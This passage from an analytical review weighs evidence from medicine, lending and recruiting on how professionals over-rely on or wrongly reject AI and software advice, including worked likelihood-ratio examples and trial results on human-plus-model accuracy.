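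Evidence on alert fatigue is thin. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a way to measure it. Only one review gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated that measure.

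They also point out that a doctor who is tired of alerts in general would likely override every kind at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Doctors may have misjudged how serious those particular alerts were. If so, the remedy is to make the severity clearer rather than to cut the number of alerts, which could remove some that patients need.

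Prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode 70% on average. Fatigue could explain this difference, but so could expertise, since doctors who see many kidney patients may know more about which drugs those patients can take. Cho and colleagues found that frequent overriders' decisions were only slightly less appropriate than other prescribers' decisions. A large effect of fatigue should have produced a bigger gap.

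Fatigue less easily explains the results for a more targeted alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of the warnings overall and between 60% and 66% in each year from 2020 to 2024. Emergency doctors accepted 96% and rheumatologists 43%. Acceptance differed most clearly by drug history. Doctors accepted 40% of the warnings about patients with a record of taking one of these painkillers before and 96% of the rest.

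Someone dismissing alerts out of habit would not distinguish between them so consistently. These doctors apparently thought a patient who had already taken the drug was at less risk. They may have been wrong, since a patient can tolerate a short course of a painkiller and be harmed by a longer one, but fewer alerts would not correct such an error of judgment.

### Not looking, discounting and rejecting

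A low rate of use or acceptance can come from three different behaviours. People may never look at the advice, may look at it but discount it (automation neglect), or may weigh it properly and reject it for a good reason. Records often combine these behaviours. Ray and colleagues, for example, counted non-response, partial response and outright dismissal all as overrides.

A 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* gives unusually direct evidence of doctors not looking at a tool's advice. It tested Shaked, a tool built on several large language models that suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency doctors. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no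 harm to patients, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

Doctors also used the tool less as their shifts went on. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of their patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours and one in fifteen after eight. The odds were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation.

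Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but other things also change over a shift. The department may get more crowded, for example, or more patients may already have their treatment settled. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks, since doctors presumably started each shift rested. Some may have tried the tool out of curiosity and found that its output, even when appropriate, mostly matched what they already planned to do.

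It is unclear whether the doctors lost anything by not looking. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that the developers at Rambam hospital in Haifa claim much larger gains, including a 25-minute cut in the wait for a specialist. Low use in the trial may have hidden savings of that size, but if the tool can't save that much time, the doctors who stopped opening it made a sensible choice.

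When doctors don't act on a low-priority alert, it can be hard to tell whether they rejected it or never read it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that graded its prescribing alerts by severity. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the orders that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The reminders covered lower risks, so doctors had reason to reject many of them. Yet if doctors had read them all and agreed with one in 20, the reminders would have stopped five times as many orders. Most probably went unread, though the counts alone cannot prove it.

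An override can also postpone a decision rather than reject the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts recommending treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them, and in 88% of those overrides the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A second reading before a new prescription is often good practice. But choosing a reason from a list is also a quick way to close the alert, so the 88% figure shows only what doctors said they would do. To learn whether they had rejected right advice, someone would have to check whether the measurement was repeated.

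Discounting is harder to detect in records like these because it happens in the person's head. Researchers can measure it by asking for a judgment before and after the person sees the advice, then comparing the actual change with the change the advice warranted. Agarwal and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the radiologists in their study gave the model's advice too little weight on average.

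### Bankers with the final say

Evidence from finance is scarcer, but one experiment recorded judgments before and after advice from working professionals. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They trained a model on about a million past loans from a lending platform to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training.

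Twenty-seven experienced bankers then each assessed ten loans, drawn from a set of 24 whose outcomes the researchers knew. The bankers saw the seven facts the model used, including the borrower's income, the interest rate and the purpose of the loan. They rated each loan's risk and recommended whether to invest. They then saw the model's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers chose two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid the banker €10 for each correct one.

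The bankers moved towards the model's rating after seeing it, but their final recommendations matched the model's in only 70% of the 270 cases. Their accuracy was three percentage points below the model's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice.

This result is evidence against the idea that professionals always do harm when they can overrule a model, but it is weaker evidence that the overrides were harmless. With only 27 bankers, it is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The three-point deficit across all cases implies that the bankers were right in roughly 45% of the disagreements.

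That is about what one would expect, because the bankers had no contextual information about the borrowers. The experiment doesn't show the value of overrides like the one in the invented bakery case.

The bankers did help in the second stage, when customers chose how to invest after receiving advice either from the model alone or from a banker working with it. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans, and did better financially as a result. Those told that the same advice came from a banker alone followed it about as closely, which suggests that customers did not think the combination was more accurate. A follow-up experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the adviser. A person who does not make a recommendation more accurate can therefore still make people less likely to reject good advice, although the same trust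 would also make bad advice more persuasive.

### Mortgages that the software would approve

Mortgage lending is a closer match to excessive second-guessing, because US lenders commonly run applications through automated underwriting systems and can still refuse an applicant whom the software recommends approving. The software relies on the income and assets entered in the application, so a refusal may be sound if the lender later finds that payslips do not support the stated income. A refusal may also be a mistake, or a sign that the lender treats some applicants worse than others.

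In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) used the underwriting software's recommendations to investigate racial bias in lending decisions. The software does not take race into account, but it was less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. These differences in risk explained most of the gap in refusal rates between minority and white applicants. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, at least part of which was due to other risk factors that the researchers could not directly observe.

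Lenders' discretion therefore seems to add much less to racial gaps in refusals than earlier research suggested. One or two percentage points would still mean 10 to 20 extra refusals for every 1,000 minority applicants, and a market-wide average can hide lenders who discriminate far more. The study also does not show how often lenders were wrong to overrule an approval, because refused applicants have no repayment record for the loan they were denied.

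## Why an unclear division of labour produces both failures

To some extent, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are faults of different people. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they began to use software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Some rejected half of the software's positive flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. On average, the radiologists rejected 30% of these flags at first and 12% by the second year. The drop may mean that they learned when the software was reliable, or that they stopped checking its flags.

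A single habit of reasoning can also produce both failures in the same person. The best evidence for this is Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with 227 radiologists.

### The radiology experiment

The radiologists assessed old chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists were told in the instructions that the AI, a neural network called CheXpert, used only the image. They also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start.

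For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI, either in sessions at least two weeks apart or first without it and then with it. Comparing their answers shows how each radiologist's estimates changed.

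The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, which is a small gain but means the radiologists could use information that the AI did not have.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it when it rated a finding as very unlikely, but less accurate when the prediction fell in the middle of the range. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, and made those who were already confident that a finding was absent less accurate.

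A perfectly rational reader would not do worse, on average, with extra information, because they could ignore it. The losses in the middle of the range therefore mean that the radiologists combined the two sources wrongly.

The 78% figure depends on who defines the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, instead of the five specialists, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The pattern of gains and losses was similar under either standard, so the argument that radiologists make a mistake when combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment does not depend on the AI being better than most of them.

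### Two mistakes in combining evidence

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a disease. If a feature on an X-ray is six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, its ratio is 6. A reader can multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence only if the two pieces are independent, which roughly means that neither repeats information in the other.

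Suppose 10% of the patients who come for an X-ray have a certain disease, which makes the odds 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning it is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. This raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI's score has a likelihood ratio of 8, and multiplying by that gives odds of 48 to 9, or 84%. But the score is high largely because of the same shadow. If the radiologist's reading and the score together have a likelihood ratio of only 12, the score should only double the radiologist's odds, to 12 to 9, or 57%.

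Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect. A reader makes the same mistake by counting a story in two newspapers as two independent reports when both got it from the same news agency.

Automation neglect, or giving the score too little weight, is a different mistake. Suppose the radiologist and the AI have independent evidence, and the prior odds of disease are 1/9. The radiologist relies on the patient's history, which makes the disease less likely and has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The AI's score is based on the image and has a likelihood ratio of 20. A radiologist who ignored the score would put the probability of disease at 3%. The correct odds are 1/9 × 1/4 × 20, or 5 to 9, which is a probability of 36%.

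In the formula for combining a score with one's own information, half weight means b = 0.5. Halving a number's logarithm is the same as taking the number's square root, so the radiologist multiplies the odds by about 4.5 instead of 20 and arrives at a probability of 11%. If follow-up is worthwhile above 20%, the radiologist wrongly sends the patient home.

The outcome is bad, but the AI did not cause it, since the radiologist would have sent the patient home without the AI too. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that the AI cannot worsen the decisions of someone who weighs their own evidence correctly and only gives too little weight to what the score adds. The radiologist started at 3% and should have ended at 36%, so any partial adjustment lands between the two. If that adjustment crosses the threshold for action, the correct probability is also past the threshold. Any change the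 AI makes to this person's decision is therefore an improvement.

Double counting has no such guarantee, because the adjustment can overshoot the correct answer or go in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist recognizes the shadow as an old scar, which leaves the patient at the ordinary 10%. Taken alone, the AI's score still has a ratio of 8, because scars of this kind look like disease. But it adds nothing once the radiologist has explained the shadow, so the correct answer is still 10%, with no follow-up. A radiologist who gives the score half weight but treats it as independent evidence reaches 24% and orders a scan.

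The table applies that one habit, half weight and no allowance for overlap, to all three patients.

| Patient | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Correct combination | Half weight, overlap ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow that may be disease | 40% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Shadow that is an old scar | 10% | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Reassuring history, worrying image | 3% | 69% | 36% | 11% |

If the threshold for follow-up is 20%, the radiologist follows wrong advice about the scar and rejects correct advice about the patient with the reassuring history. The suspicious shadow needs follow-up at any of these estimates, so the inflated estimate would matter only for a decision with a higher threshold, such as a risky treatment that is justified above 60%.

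A general instruction to trust the AI more or less won't help this radiologist. If they gave the AI full weight, their estimate for the patient with the reassuring history would be correct, but their estimate for the scar would rise to 47%. If they gave it less weight, the estimate for the scar would improve, but the one for the other patient would be even further off. To get both right, the radiologist has to know how much each score adds to what they have already taken into account.

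### What the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. The best-fitting version of the formula treated the score as independent evidence and gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. On average, then, the radiologists made both mistakes, ignoring the overlap and discounting the AI.

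The two mistakes can offset each other. For the suspicious shadow in the table, weighting the score at 0.26 and the radiologist's own reading fully gives 53%, close to the correct 57%. But for the patient with the reassuring history, the same weights give 6%, when the correct answer is 36%.

The radiologists ignored the overlap, which also explains why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm. Each of the two findings in the main analysis was present in roughly 15% of patients. A score of 30% is twice that, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate. But if the image already looks suspicious to the radiologist, a middling score from the same image is a reason for doubt. When the score was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

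To test this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap should affect them. In 22.5% of cases, it should push the estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In 52.4%, it should push the estimate in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error grew by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1%, there was no risk of overshooting, and the error fell by 9.5 points. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out, which is why the AI made no difference on average.

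The formula predicts the direction of these changes much better than their size. Where the error fell by 9.5 points, the formula predicts a fall of only 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues also did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The results are therefore better evidence about the kind of mistake the radiologists made than about the exact weights. Neglect alone is guaranteed to do no harm only if the weight on the radiologist's own reading is exactly 1, but here it is only close to that, at 0.88.

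Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and became more accurate by doing so. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that they fear liability and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them.

Averages also hide differences between people. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. A reanalysis by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among those who judged their own ability more accurately.

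If overlap is the problem, a better model may not solve it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines how a person who always ignores overlap is affected by it, measuring overlap as the share of the model's information that is redundant given what the person knows. When overlap is low, the person still gains from the model's advice. When it is intermediate, a weak model makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When it is high, the person with advice never does better than the person or the model alone, whichever is better.

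Amin and colleagues also show that overlap stays roughly constant as a model improves, provided the model still draws on the same pool of sources. A hospital that buys a better model for reading chest X-rays would then have about as much overlap as before. These results apply to an idealized person who, unlike the radiologists, does not discount the model. Discounting would reduce some of the harm.

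### When people stop checking

Low effort does not seem to explain the radiologists' results. They took about 4% longer with the AI than without it, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. In other settings, though, people may put in less effort because a model is there.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) offers a simple theory of why people check less as models improve. A person deciding a yes-or-no case can check it thoroughly or go by the model's signal. If they dislike the effort of checking as much as a 10% chance of being wrong, they will check only when the signal leaves the probability of "yes" between 10% and 90%. A more accurate model leaves fewer cases in that range, so the person checks less and misses the errors that remain. In this theory, decisions are perfect with a useless model, because the person checks everything, and with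 a flawless one, but worse with models in between.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each candidate had scored. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and he told them which in the instructions. The figures below are approximate because they come from his regressions, and they cover the last 32 applications, after a practice round with feedback.

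| Tool | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% tool spent ten seconds more. This suggests that the worse tool made recruiters more attentive, not that the better tool made them less attentive, as Dell'Acqua concludes. The extra time brought little improvement. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the two groups, which was not statistically significant. Recruiters with the 75% tool did do better on a ten-point scale that took account of how confident they were in each decision, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

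In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had always agreed with it. They rejected its advice on about 26 of every 100 applications. To end up with 74 correct decisions, they must have been right in about 8 of those rejections and wrong in about 18. They also followed the tool in about 7 of its 15 mistakes. So the same group showed both failures, and rejecting good advice caused more than twice as many errors as following bad advice. This split is rough, since the same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe.

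Dell'Acqua's theory leaves out the harm from those wrong rejections because it assumes that anyone who makes an effort is always right. His recruiters were right 72% of the time without help, so when they disagreed with the 85%-accurate tool, they were usually wrong.

It is also unclear what made the recruiters with the 75% tool take longer. Collins notes that the two descriptions differed in wording as well as percentage. The better tool was described as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

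### What lenders and clinicians think their role is

Each participant in these two experiments had to make the whole decision and was given a second opinion on it, with no defined share of the judgment. Interviews with lenders and clinicians suggest that the division of responsibility at work is often not much clearer.

For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' software gives each application a green, red or yellow light. Front-desk staff should generally approve a green application and reject a red one. A yellow light means the software has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software.

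That division of labour is clear on paper, but the interviewees disagreed about what the person contributes. Most regarded human expertise as central and superior, while others thought the software's recommendations were more objective. Züger and colleagues suggest that these beliefs affect how often staff depart from the software's recommendation.

The software applied fixed rules that the banks' managers had chosen, but people who worked closely with it called it AI, and some considerably overestimated what it could do. A loan officer who believes the software has learned from thousands of past loans may defer to it on matters its rules don't cover.

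Two of the interviewees' examples show how hard it is to define the person's share of the work. In one, a man had accepted severance pay that would support him until his pension began in ten months, but the software treated him as having no income. In the other, an application looked sound until a colleague objected that the bank had once had a default in the same industry. Both times, someone used information that the software did not have. The pension information fills a real gap in the data, whereas one old default is very weak evidence about a different borrower. A rule that lets staff overrule the software whenever they know something extra would allow both decisions.

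In medicine, much of the uncertainty is about responsibility. The doctors interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said they were accountable for the diagnosis, even though they did not fully control how the AI worked. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, an article about research in Danish hospitals, describes an extreme version in which some triage tools in effect make the decision, and the clinician carries it out and may still have to answer for it.

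People who plan to use the same tool can disagree about which tasks they will still do. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews with prospective users of software for ruling out heart disease. Of the 11 health professionals interviewed, seven expected the cardiologist's role to stay the same and five expected other staff to take over part of it, so at least one expected both.

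This uncertainty could lead people to rely on the software too little or too much. Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were reluctant to rely on AI where legal responsibility was unsettled, which would tend to make them neglect good advice. Züger and colleagues describe the opposite pressure in banks, where staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the software. Some of the Danish clinicians compromised by making their own assessment before consulting the AI, so that they still felt in charge of the decision.

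These accounts make it plausible that unclear roles lead to both failures, but they do not show that it happens. None of the interview studies measured whether decisions were right, so we cannot tell from them whether, for example, loan officers who are unsure of their role make worse decisions than those who are sure of it. Roles may also become clearer as staff use the software. Galsgaard and Buch, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, studied two Danish hospitals and found staff learning on the job when to trust, question or override the software.

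### Unclear roles or a difficult task

The radiology experiment supports a narrower version of Rajpurkar and Topol's claim that an unclear division of labour contributes to both failures. The radiologists and the AI judged the same image, and the radiologists did not correctly separate what the AI added from what they had already seen. This is one kind of unclear division, and the worked examples show how it can produce both failures.

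Two details of the experiment count against the broader claim. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the image, so they could in principle tell which evidence they shared with it and which only they had. Yet the AI was no more useful to them when they had the clinical history, which gave them information the AI lacked, than when they did not.

The radiologists could not tell how much a particular AI score added to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues could estimate this only by training a machine-learning program on the radiologists' readings, the AI's scores and the specialists' verdicts. Nobody could make that estimate by eye in the roughly three minutes a case took. A clearer job description would not have provided it either, although a different arrangement, such as sending each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, would have made it unnecessary.

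The studies so far give good evidence that people find it difficult to combine their own judgment with a model's, but only suggestive evidence that unclear roles make them worse at it. None of the studies compared the same task with clear and unclear roles. Agarwal and colleagues varied what the radiologists saw, and Dell'Acqua varied how good the tool was.

A direct test would give every radiologist the same images, histories and AI estimates. A randomly chosen half would diagnose as usual. The other half would have a narrower job, such as deciding whether the history justifies raising or lowering the AI's estimate. If Rajpurkar and Topol are right, the second group should follow wrong advice less often and also reject correct advice less often.

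## Testing whether the person adds anything to the model

Before an institution divides a judgment between a person and a model, it has to find out what each contributes. It needs results on the same cases from the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. A hospital that compares doctors who have the software with doctors who don't will learn whether the software helps, but to learn whether the doctors help, it has to compare doctors using the software with the software alone.

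Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge the same 1,000 old applications.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 700 | 80 |
| **Officer wrong** | 150 | 70 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the model is right in 850 and the officer in 780. An officer who used the model perfectly would be right in 930, by overriding it only in the 80 cases where the officer alone was right. But the two disagree in 230 cases, and nothing shows which 80 those are. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an override is worth making only when it is more likely than not to be right, and the officer's initial judgment is right in just 35% of the disagreements. If the officer made 820 correct decisions with the model's help, the bank could truthfully report that result as four percentage points better than the officer alone or three points worse than the model alone.

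*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short when the AI outperformed people. The average is now mostly of historical interest because models have improved so much. But if the pattern still holds, better models make it harder for a person and a model together to beat the model alone.

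### Person against model

A lending experiment compared people with a model but did not test them working together. A top-ten US car lender launched automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced 140,000 loans, according to a 2021 presentation by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable, a gain of 2.7 percentage points over the human underwriters' 26.4%, and had a 6.8% lower default rate, a difference of 1.6 points.

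Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, where complexity meant how hard a default was to predict from the data, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly steady. Lenders who send borderline applications to underwriters assume the opposite, that people are most useful where the data are least decisive.

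Some of the gap came from incentives. The underwriters were bidding for loans, so offering a low interest rate improved their chance of winning one. The lender imposed stricter terms on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters could bid more freely just below that limit. On loans just below it, the machine's profit advantage grew to 27.9%, and its default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower. Across all loans, the machine also charged about 0.44 points more interest, which accounts for part of its extra profit. An underwriter who offers a low rate to win a bad loan may know that it is bad, so the experiment is weaker evidence about human judgment than the headline figures suggest.

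Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has the same gap in its design. The system uses a panel of AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that it was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians on more typical emergency cases.

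These differences are large, so anyone who assumes that a generalist will improve the system's answer has the burden of proof. But the study compared physicians without the system to the system without physicians, so it didn't test whether a physician using the system would do better than the system alone. Dmytro Syzov (2026), reporting on the study for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and neither took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also didn't establish what would have happened to patients.

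In an earlier version of the study, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, raised the further objection that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. Physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials, which partly answers this objection.

The most important omission for handoff design is contextual information. A simulated case is a fixed file, and the doctor and the system can use only what is in it. On a ward, a doctor can see that a patient is limping, or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago. If doctors contribute mainly by finding such things out, a simulation cannot measure their contribution. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations for real patients with those of physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

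### Doctors who did no better than their software

The 2026 ALLIANCE trial included all three comparisons. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three patients with rare rheumatic diseases from published case reports. The physicians first answered on their own. Half then consulted the software, while the other half could use any resource except a language model, according to the trial's registry entry as copied by Syfrah. The first row below comes from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

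| | First choice correct | Correct diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before any help | 22–23% | – |
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Physicians with the software | 33.3% | 49.2% |
| Software alone | 33.3% | 47.6% |

The software raised physicians' accuracy by 11 points, but ordinary resources raised it by 12. Physicians with the software were faster, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the others. The ten-point difference in the last column was not statistically significant.

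Physicians using the software scored almost exactly the same as the software alone. The investigators' exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance, which suggests that physicians were not making many good corrections and an equal number of bad ones. Their average confidence also rose from 39% to 57%, and was well above their accuracy both before and after.

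The trial included only three patients, so it is weak evidence about anything beyond their three diseases. The results could have been very different with a set of patients for whom the software got two diagnoses right instead of one. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, so it is also hard to say what a specialist would have added.

Medical students did better in a similar trial. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students using a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the students without the model. Perhaps they spent the extra time questioning the model's answer, while the physicians in ALLIANCE mostly accepted it. This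 is only a guess, because the two trials differed in many other ways, but a hospital could test it by setting a minimum time per case for half of its doctors.

### What loan officers know that the model does not

In both rheumatology trials, everyone worked from a written case, but loan officers can often learn more by phone. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) separates how officers used the file from what they learned outside it.

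The data covered more than 30,000 small-business loans that a Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no scoring model and assigned applicants to officers at random. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so after accepting an applicant, an officer mainly decided how much to lend. Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment. On the rest, he reshuffled each month's loan sizes so that the borrowers the model ranked safest got the largest loans, up to the amount they had asked for. He estimated that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

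Liu's model found 147 variables that helped predict repayment, but each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56. Officers also seemed to add up the factors one by one and miss how they interacted, for instance if education matters more in some industries than in others. When they saw alarming figures, such as a collapse in cash flow, they cut loans by more than the risk justified. These figures were a real warning sign, present for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't.

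Liu then trained a separate model for each officer to predict from the file how large a loan the officer would approve. Any difference between the predicted and actual loan had to come from photographs of the business, phone calls to the borrower or the family, or whim. The difference strongly predicted repayment, which whim would not do. Officers also gathered more information from outside the file after seeing an alarming figure, when a phone call is most likely to be useful. A bank that tested these officers on files alone would have measured only the part of their work that they did less well.

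People may also sometimes improve on a model's reading of the file. LendingClub, a US lending platform, chose some borrowers at random for a person to verify. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that those reviewed by a person paid higher interest rates. The increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. Woo and colleagues conclude that reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. But verification can also turn up new information, such as a payslip that doesn't match the stated income, and that seems at least as likely an explanation.

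The field experiment in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) shows where such knowledge is useful. It involved 428 suppliers who lend to business customers by letting them pay later. All subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit line. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line if they had information the model lacked.

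Both groups could depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared less discretion with more. Suppliers with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer large increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among their customers than among the other group's.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with an online presence, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that a person helps most where the model has little data. It also implies that people will add less as models gain access to more data, and the experiment is already eight years old.

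Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made late payment worse. Those suppliers may have knowingly accepted some late payment to win sales, because total orders grew much faster in the group with the slider. The model was built only to predict late payment, and a test that counted only late payments would score that decision as an error. Two months is too short to know whether the sales were worth it, and Costello and colleagues did not register their subgroups in advance, so exactly where people help remains uncertain.

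### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers to make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. One reason was a new 24% cap on its interest rates, which limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers. Another was that competition had pushed the company towards a broader set of clients, whom officers were likely to learn more about from an interview than from the data.

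The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application to a loan officer at random. The officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, together with the employee who took the application, and then decides. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

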